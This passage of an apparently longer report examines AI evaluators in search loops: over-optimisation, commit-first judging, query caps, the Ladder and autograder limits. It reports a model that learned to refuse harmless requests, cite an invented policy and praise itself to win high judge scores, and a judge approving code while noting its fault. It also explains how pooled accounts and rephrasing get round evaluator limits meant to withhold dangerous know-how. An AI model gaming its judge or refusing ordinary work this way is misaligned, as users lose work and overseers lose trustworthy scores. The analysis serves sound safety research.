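2. Each program receives a score, based half on tests and half on Opus 4.8's judgement.
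3. The two best programs guide the next eight.
4. The loop runs for twelve rounds and produces 96 programs.

Separate hidden tests checked whether the programs were correct, and the loop never received the results. Gozel counted a program as accepted but wrong if it scored at least 0.8 and failed the hidden tests.

One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch, so that (1, 2) and (2, 3) become (1, 3). In two runs with different random seeds, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs were accepted but wrong. The winning program also merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which don't touch, and none of the visible tests covered such a case. Opus 4.8 found the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score.

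Gozel then repeated the runs with commit-first judging. The table compares the results for this task and for a second task, reading durations written as text. Final correctness is the average share of hidden tests passed in the last round.

| Task and method | Accepted but wrong, of 96 | Final correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, usual judging | 90 and 93 | 67% in both runs |
| Intervals, commit-first | 0 and 0 | 100% in both runs |
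| Durations, usual judging | 37 and 41 | 100% in both runs |
| Durations, commit-first | 50 and 75 | 96% in one run, 67% in the other |

Commit-first judging eliminated the problem on intervals, where Opus 4.8's own solution was right. It made the problem worse on durations, where Opus 4.8's solution wrongly accepted badly formed text. In one of those runs, the programs ended up 67 per cent correct, the same as Opus 4.8's solution, but their average score was 0.99.

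Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, judged intervals better. With the usual method, it wrongly accepted only 4 of 96 programs. Gozel had also asked both judges to solve each task three times. Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time and Opus 4.8 only once. Neither solved the duration task. This check cost about 3 pence for Haiku 4.5 and 15 pence for Opus 4.8, and it correctly indicated where commit-first judging would be safe.

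The experiment shows that these failures can happen with capable models and ordinary settings, but not how common they are. It covered four small tasks, and on two of them Sonnet 5 wrote correct programs from the start, so the judge had no incorrect programs to misjudge. The main comparisons had two runs each, and the smaller judge, Haiku 4.5, had only one, so its result doesn't show that smaller judges are generally safer. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the tests and results so that others can check them.

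Commit-first judging also changes what an evaluation-only restriction withholds, because the evaluator has to write a complete solution before judging a draft and then keep that solution from the user. If the search ends at that solution, the user has recovered the withheld text, including any mistakes in it. The method doesn't carry over directly to grant proposals, because two good proposals may have almost nothing in common.

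Few evaluators seem to use it so far. Gozel examined 24 default settings from eight suppliers of judging software, all for tasks where committing first would make sense, and none had the judge do so. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers when given this kind of instruction.

### Judges that reason at length

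*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to let the evaluator reason before it gives a score. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a gold judge, in this case OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to predict these scores, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning, and then trained three language models to earn high scores from the smaller judges.

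Training against judges that scored immediately led to ordinary over-optimisation. Most of the models eventually earned the top score from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the gold judge fell. A larger judge only delayed this. With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores kept rising, so a researcher looking only at the scores would have concluded that the method worked.

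A model based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented policy against them, and praise its own refusal. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it wrote no essay. The researchers found the same strategy throughout more than 100 answers they inspected. Adding a warning about it to the gold judge's instructions didn't solve the problem.

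The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as its judge, the model scored 89.6 per cent, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. The models based on Qwen scored lower there, so the result may depend on the starting model. Users can also write misleading drafts deliberately, and Zhou cites research in which trivial additions to a wrong answer made strong judges accept it.

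This result exposes a weakness in the gold-model method, which measures over-optimisation as disagreement between two AI judges and so misses any flaw they share. The curves from Gao and colleagues and from Aouad and colleagues may therefore underestimate the loss of quality that people would notice.

### Whether users can test drafts for themselves

A flawed evaluator gives the user less real capability than its scores suggest, and it can lead the user to believe that bad work is good. But the user can check the work without the evaluator. A programmer can run the program, and a chemist can try the synthesis in the laboratory.

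Testing recovers much of the evaluator's value. If one plan in 1,000 works, a chemist without an evaluator needs an average of 1,000 laboratory attempts to find one that does. With the earlier error rates (t = 0.95 and f = 0.02), 4.5 per cent of accepted plans work, so a chemist who tests only those needs an average of about 22. The table adds this flawed evaluator to the earlier comparison for a chemist with five laboratory attempts and up to 10,000 queries, assuming that its mistakes are independent.

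| Plans that would work | No evaluator | Flawed evaluator | Perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 21% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0005% | 0.02% | 1% |

Even a flawed evaluator gives the chemist whose plans work one time in 1,000 a fair chance of success. A developer who wants to withhold a dangerous skill therefore can't rely on the evaluator's mistakes for protection, especially against someone who can make many attempts.

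Assuming that mistakes are independent is optimistic, though. In Gozel's interval runs, nearly all the programs were wrong, and the loop built each batch from the previous batch's winners. If the chemist's five accepted plans all descend from one earlier plan, they may fail for the same reason, and the chemist would learn little more from five attempts than from one. A failed attempt can still be useful if it shows what went wrong. Running the winning program on (1, 2) and (3, 4) would have exposed its fault, and adding that case to the visible tests would have steered the search away from that fault.

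Much depends on the time, materials and risk a real test involves. Running a program takes seconds, and a programmer with thorough tests may hardly need an AI judge. A synthesis uses up materials and can injure the chemist if the approved plan is unsafe. A beginner is also less likely than an expert to notice a dangerous step before starting. The grant applicant's only real test is the funder's decision, which comes after the deadline.

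## Limiting how often and how precisely the evaluator answers

An operator can limit how many answers a user gets and how much each answer reveals, even without controlling where the user's drafts come from. A cap on the number of answers gives a guarantee against every search method, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

### The most that B answers can add

Suppose the evaluator gives B answers, each with k possible values, and the user then settles on one final draft. Let q be the chance that this draft is good. Let p be the chance that the best single draft the user could produce without the evaluator, using every other tool they have, is good. Then q is at most k<sup>B</sup> × p. To prove it, imagine that the user loses access to the evaluator and guesses its answers:

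1. The user follows the same search method but makes up each answer, choosing at random among the k values.
2. With probability 1/k<sup>B</sup>, all the made-up answers match those the evaluator would have given.
3. When they match, the user writes the same drafts and ends with the same final draft. The guessing user therefore succeeds with probability at least q/k<sup>B</sup>.
4. Nobody without the evaluator can succeed with probability above p. So q/k<sup>B</sup> is at most p, and q is at most k<sup>B</sup> × p.

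The proof doesn't depend on how clever the user is or how accurate the evaluator is. If p is 10<sup>−12</sup> and the user gets 20 yes-or-no answers, q is at most 2<sup>20</sup> × 10<sup>−12</sup>, or about one in a million.

The bound is much lower if the evaluator only passes or fails whole drafts and the user stops at the first pass. The first pass can come on any of the B queries or not at all, so there are only B + 1 possible sequences of answers. The guessing user picks one and is right with probability 1/(B + 1), so q is at most (B + 1) × p. With 20 verdicts, the bound is 2.1 × 10<sup>−11</sup>, about 50,000 times smaller than for 20 arbitrary yes-or-no answers.

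The table gives the highest possible chance of success when p is 10<sup>−12</sup>. "No limit" means the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't restrict the chance of success.

| Answers | Pass/fail, stopping at the first pass | Any yes-or-no answers | Scores from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 1% |
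| 20 | 2.1 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | No limit |
| 40 | 4.1 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | No limit | No limit |

Some searches reach these bounds, so nobody can lower them without knowing more about the evaluator. In the letter puzzle, a user with B pass/fail verdicts can test B strings and, if all fail, pick one more, for exactly B + 1 guesses. A user who can ask whether the correct string is in the first half of an alphabetical list of the remaining candidates doubles their chance of guessing it with every answer.

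In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) use the same kind of counting to protect data analysts from false findings. They prove that if a bad outcome has probability at most β for each sequence of answers fixed in advance, then its probability when the analyst reacts to the real answers is at most β times the number of possible answer sequences.

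The same counting method applies when the evaluator stops after a set number of "yes" answers. Over 20 queries, a limit of two allows 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible sequences of answers, and a limit of five allows 21,700. The guarantee therefore weakens when the evaluator also judges beginnings or separate parts of a draft, because a user can collect many "yes" answers before finishing the whole draft.

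### When the bound gives no protection

Written criticism makes the bound useless. If a comment has 20 words and each could be any of 1,000, there are 10<sup>60</sup> possible comments, so a single comment raises the bound to at least 1 unless p is below 10<sup>−60</sup>. The comment may still reveal very little, but we can't establish that by counting possible comments.

An operator can restore a guarantee by making the evaluator choose each answer from a fixed list, as the low-bandwidth Oracle does. With 50 standard comments, five answers multiply p by at most 50<sup>5</sup>, or about 310 million, so a user who starts at 10<sup>−12</sup> has at most a 0.03 per cent chance. After eight answers, the bound is above 1 again and no longer guarantees anything.

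The number of possible answers, k, must also include every other response the user can observe, such as a refusal, an error message or a noticeably slow reply.

A cap on the number of verdicts protects little when p, the chance that a single draft is good, is already large. If one draft in ten is good, nine pass/fail verdicts are enough to raise the upper bound on the user's chance of getting a good draft to 1. The actual chance is 65 per cent if the drafts are independent and the verdicts are accurate.

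The operator also has to know p, but if 10,000 test drafts all fail, that shows only that p is probably below 3 in 10,000. If it is, limiting the user to 20 pass/fail verdicts keeps their chance of success below about 0.6 per cent, but limiting them to 20 comparisons guarantees no such bound. The estimate of p also assumes that the user's source of drafts will be no better than the tester's.

### Coarser scores

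A score with fewer possible values lowers k, but users can often get around the rounding. Suppose the evaluator in the letter puzzle reports only whether a draft has at least three right letters. A random draft passes about once in 104 tries. The user then replaces letters in the passing draft one at a time until it fails, which usually takes only a few queries.

The failing draft has exactly two right letters, so correcting any wrong letter makes it pass again. The user can test every alternative in every position with at most 300 more queries. If the evaluator instead requires six right letters, a user submitting random drafts needs about 400,000 queries to get the first pass. A coarse verdict is a strong defence only when its threshold is far above what the user can reach without help.

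Giving less precise answers immediately hurts honest users. With only pass/fail results, an applicant who turns a hopeless proposal into a nearly fundable one reads "fail" both times and may abandon a good revision. Programming students also seem to do better with more detailed feedback. *A Survey on Feedback Types in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (2025) compared compiler error messages, standard test results, and feedback written by a language model among over 200 students at two universities. Students rated the test results most helpful, but they performed significantly better with the AI's feedback.

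### Noisy scores

An evaluator can add a random error to each score to hide small differences between drafts. If it draws a new error every time, the user can reduce the error by submitting the same draft repeatedly and averaging the scores. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error and Δ the difference the user wants to detect. The average of r scores has a standard deviation of σ/√r, which falls to Δ when r = σ<sup>2</sup>/Δ<sup>2</sup>.

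For example, if fresh noise gives each score out of 100 a typical error of 10 points, averaging 25 repeats reduces the error to 2 points. Reliably comparing two drafts that differ by 2 points takes several times as many repeats. This slows a program down but doesn't stop it. The noise does the most harm to applicants who ask only once, because they get the full 10-point error.

The operator can prevent simple averaging by storing the error for each draft and returning the same score whenever the user resubmits that draft. But the user can get a new error by moving a comma, so the evaluator also has to recognise nearly identical drafts.

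### Refusing near-duplicate drafts

An evaluator that recognises near-duplicate drafts could refuse to judge them. This would block the simplest letter-by-letter search, but not the random tests that Erdős and Rényi analysed. Two random strings of zeros and ones differ in about half their digits, so none of the submissions would look like duplicates.

With ordinary text, a user can have an unrestricted language model reword the whole draft while changing only one point of substance. An evaluator that compares the wording of drafts would miss the similarity. If it compared substance instead, it would also refuse honest users who do the most natural thing, which is to fix one fault and ask whether the draft is now better.

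### Delays

A delay between answers limits their total number only if the user has a deadline. An applicant with a week left can get 14 answers from an evaluator that replies every 12 hours. At that rate, a search of 10,000 queries would take nearly 14 years. But a chemist who needs 50 answers and has no deadline can finish in 25 days.

Delays can also penalize users who submit too early. According to CSE 160's *rate limit* page, students can get one grade an hour from the course's grading system. A student who submits again before the hour is up gets no new grade and has to wait another full hour.

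### Pooled accounts

In the bound, B is the total number of answers available to everyone working together, so a cap on each account guarantees nothing unless the operator also limits the number of accounts. Pooling multiplies the pass/fail bound roughly by the number of accounts, but the comparison bound grows exponentially with that number. If p is again 10<sup>−12</sup>, two accounts with 20 comparisons each can collect 40 answers, enough to lift the bound above 1. With pass/fail verdicts, 20,000 accounts could collect 400,000 answers and still have at most a 4 in 10 million chance, as long as they all stop at the first pass.

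Identity checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts, though honest users lose some privacy and groups of real people can still share answers. A shared cap on all drafts for the same purpose would address the sharing, but the first few applicants to a popular grant programme could use up everyone's allowance.

### Climbing a leaderboard without learning anything

The closest worked-out theory of repeated queries comes from machine-learning competitions. Entrants receive thousands of cases, such as photographs, and predict a label for each, such as "good" or "bad". The organiser hides the correct labels and shows each entrant's score on a public leaderboard. Entrants can submit repeatedly, so the leaderboard acts as the evaluator in a search loop.

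Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how an entrant can climb such a leaderboard without looking at a single photograph:

1. Submit many lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50 per cent.
3. For each photograph, choose the label that most of the kept lists give it, and submit the result.

Each kept list tends to match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With m random lists and n hidden labels, the final score exceeds 50 per cent by an amount proportional to √(m/n). In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) reversed the low-scoring lists instead of discarding them. On 1,000 hidden labels, the score rose from 50 to 80 per cent within 1,000 submissions.

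The entrant has learned about those particular labels but nothing about photographs. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, only 4,000 of 12,000 labels counted towards the leaderboard, and the final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000. Their proof still works if the organiser rounds every score to the nearest 1/√n, where n is the number of labels used for the leaderboard. For 4,000 labels, that is about 1.6 percentage points.

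Entrants can still work out the correct labels when a competition hides the scores and shows only exact ranks. Zheng describes an entrant who uses one account to submit a random list of labels and a second account to submit the same list with one label changed. Their ranks show which list is better. The entrant then changes another label in the better list, submits it from the lower-ranked account, and repeats this until every label is right.

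### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard that reveals a new score only when an entrant clearly improves:

1. The organiser chooses a margin η, such as 0.01.
2. For each new submission, the organiser calculates the score on the hidden labels.
3. If it beats the entrant's displayed score by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, the leaderboard shows the old score again.

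They measure the *leaderboard error*, the largest gap at any point between the displayed score and the score that the entrant's best submission so far would get on unlimited new data. With a suitable margin, this error is very likely to be at most on the order of

(log(mn) / n)<sup>1/3</sup>

Again, m is the number of submissions. It has little effect on the Ladder's error bound because it appears only inside the logarithm. If a leaderboard shows every score, its error can grow like √(m/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log m / n). This limit is lower than the Ladder's bound, so a better design may exist.

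The proof relies on counting possible answer sequences, as does the bound on B answers. If η is 0.1, the displayed score can rise only about ten times, and by Blum and Hardt's count, 1,000 submissions can produce at most about 2<sup>183</sup> answer sequences. A leaderboard that showed one of 11 rounded scores after every submission would allow 11<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 2<sup>3,459</sup>.

To make the Ladder easier to use, Blum and Hardt designed a version that sets the margin automatically with a statistical test. They tried it on 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a photo-quality competition run by the company Kaggle. The rankings hardly changed. In the top ten, only a few neighbouring places differed from Kaggle's ranking, so the method would have done little harm to honest entrants.

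However, Zheng found a way to raise an entrant's score under the automatic version. The entrant starts with a list of half 1s and half 0s, then swaps one 1 with one 0 in each new submission. The automatic margin shrinks when two submissions are nearly identical, so one successful swap counts as a clear improvement. Zheng recommends a fixed margin, which requires about 1,000 hidden labels for a precision of 0.1 and about a million for 0.01.

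Pooled accounts weaken the Ladder too. If an entrant has *a* accounts, Zheng's bound on the error is proportional to the cube root of (*a* × log *m* / *n*), so eight times as many accounts double the bound. An entrant who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, and the Ladder then gives no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard.

### Why an accurate score can still help a search

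If η is smaller than the value of one letter, the Ladder wouldn't slow the letter-by-letter search, because it still shows whether a changed draft beats the best one so far. The user would find the 12-letter string within 301 submissions. 1,000 submissions may reveal 183 bits, far more than the 40 bits needed to turn a chance of 10<sup>−12</sup> into certainty.

A competition organiser wants good entries to score well and worries only about bad entries that score well. An operator withholding a dangerous synthesis doesn't want the user to find a good entry at all. A method that keeps scores accurate through more queries helps the organiser, but it also gives the user accurate answers to more queries in the search for the synthesis.

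The same is true of the reusable test sets that Dwork and colleagues designed for data analysis. Analysts often look for patterns in one set of data and check them on a second, the *holdout*. If they keep adjusting their analysis after each check, they start to fit chance patterns in the holdout too. In one simulation, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 variables at random, so that none could predict the outcome. An analyst who used the same holdout of 10,000 records to choose 500 of the variables and to test the resulting predictor would have measured an accuracy of over 63 per cent, when the true accuracy was 50 per cent.

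Their remedy, *Thresholdout*, stands between the analyst and the holdout:

1. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a predictor's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout calculates it on both the training data and the holdout.
3. If the two results differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training result, which the analyst could have calculated alone.
4. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
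5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With n records in the holdout, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in n, as long as the analyst's own data give misleading answers no more than about n<sup>2</sup> times. Most of Thresholdout's answers reveal little because they only confirm what the analyst found in their own data. An evaluation-only AI could work similarly by asking users to predict its verdict and correcting them only when they are wrong. But a chemist who can't tell good plans from bad would often need correcting, and each correction would supply knowledge they lacked.

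Such systems can also answer only a limited number of questions accurately. Suppose a system has n random records from a population and must estimate what share of the population has each property an analyst asks about. The records can support an almost exponential number of accurate answers if the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, but efficient methods exist for only roughly n<sup>2</sup> questions if each can depend on earlier answers. Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman proved that no efficient method can handle about n<sup>3</sup> such questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to the order of n<sup>2</sup>. Both results assume the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

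In Steinke and Ullman's proof, the analyst knows the population and uses the answers to work out which records the system holds, and can then ask about a property for which those records are unrepresentative. The method adapts codes for tracing pirated copies of films and software. They also prove a version that applies even to a system with unlimited computing power, provided each record contains on the order of n<sup>2</sup> yes-or-no attributes.

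This barrier doesn't protect a secret. With 1,000 records, it begins at around a million questions, ignoring constant factors, and a search may succeed long before then. Past that point, some answers may be wrong, but a user might still get enough correct ones.

The theory is more relevant to over-optimisation, where users want to avoid fooling themselves. A grant critic that reported a new score only after a clear improvement would give applicants less reason to chase tiny gains. But the Ladder's guarantee covers only errors that arise because the hidden labels are a random sample. If a critic always scores confident claims higher, limiting its answers won't correct that bias.

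### Submission limits in programming courses

Many programming courses use an *autograder*, a program that tests students' code and reports the results. Some students rely on it heavily. *Predicting student performance using data from an auto-grading system* (2021) reports a maximum of 211 submissions for a single task. At Berkeley, students began rerunning an autograder after every change to their code, and *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (2020) reports that several courses responded by limiting the number of attempts allowed in a set period.

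Such caps usually still allow enough queries for a search. Otter-Grader's *Rate Limiting* page gives the example of five submissions a day, which would allow 100 over a 20-day project. Documentation from TU Dortmund describes a limit of one graded attempt every 30 minutes, intended to prevent "mindless trial-and-error problem solving". These limits encourage students to think before they submit, but a determined user can still get many answers.

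A penalty for bad submissions can discourage trial and error more than a wait does. *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY*, by Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues, examines a University of British Columbia software course whose students worked in pairs. In one term, pairs could check their grade every 12 hours. In the next, they could check at any time, but whenever their grade fell, they permanently lost half the difference. A fall from 89 to 87, for example, capped the final grade at 99. Each pair's worst fall carried no penalty.

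| | 12-hour wait | Penalty for falling grades |
|---|---|---|
| Average submissions per pair | 8.96 | 4.62 |
| Submissions that lowered the grade | 8.5% | 2% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Average grade | 92% | 82% |

The first term's records didn't separate uploads of code from requests for a grade, so that term's count includes every upload, and the penalty may have reduced requests by less than the table suggests. The average grade fell much more than the median, which suggests that a minority of pairs did far worse. Twelve groups said they stopped at 90 to 95 per cent rather than risk a penalty, and another failed the assignment after waiting so long that it missed the deadline. About a fifth of the students surveyed mentioned stress, though nearly a third spoke well of the penalties.

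A penalty like this discourages experiments, and most of the drafts in a letter-by-letter search are failed experiments. But it works only on people who have a grade to lose, so a chemist with disposable accounts could ignore it.

Butler and Herman (2023), in *First Try, No (Autograder) Warm Up*, compared a 12-hour wait with a credit penalty in consecutive terms of a computer architecture course. Under the penalty, students had two attempts at full credit and earned less for each later one. The share of first submissions that were correct rose significantly in 7 of the 16 assignment parts compared, in one case from 53 to 76 per cent. Still, 166 of the 248 students surveyed at the start of the second term preferred the wait. Many said it would encourage them to start early, often because they could then get more full-credit attempts.

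Making people wait can also change when they work. TA-Bot, an autograder for beginners, makes students wait longer between submissions as the deadline approaches. *Unlocking Student Potential With TA-Bot* reports that students started earlier, fixed more style errors and finished their assignments faster, although the course also added a game-like incentive to start early. An "energy bar" that ran down with each submission and slowly refilled was less successful. Students simply submitted less often, according to *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects* (Leinonen, Denny and Whalley, 2022).

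Limits can also take away feedback that students would have used well. *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (2025) found that students at five community colleges who checked their feedback more often scored higher, though this may be because diligent students tend to do both.

Leinonen and colleagues compared a strict cap with a looser one in two successive years of an introductory course. In 2019, 952 students could receive feedback only at two scheduled dates before the final deadline. In 2020, 918 students could receive it immediately during the last five days, with two free attempts per task and a further 10 per cent penalty for each later attempt, up to 70 per cent. Average marks were almost the same, at 86.8 and 88.7 per cent, but the share of students who agreed that they had received helpful feedback fell from 87.5 to 71.7 per cent. The comparison is rough because the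 projects differed and the pandemic disrupted the second year, but it suggests that people can do nearly as well with two detailed reports as with feedback on demand.

Among the 85 students in 2019 who had failed the first half of the course, those who submitted on an early date averaged about 70 per cent on the project, while those who submitted only at the final deadline, and so missed those two reports, averaged 40 per cent. Some of that gap is probably because the early submitters were better organised, rather than because of the feedback.
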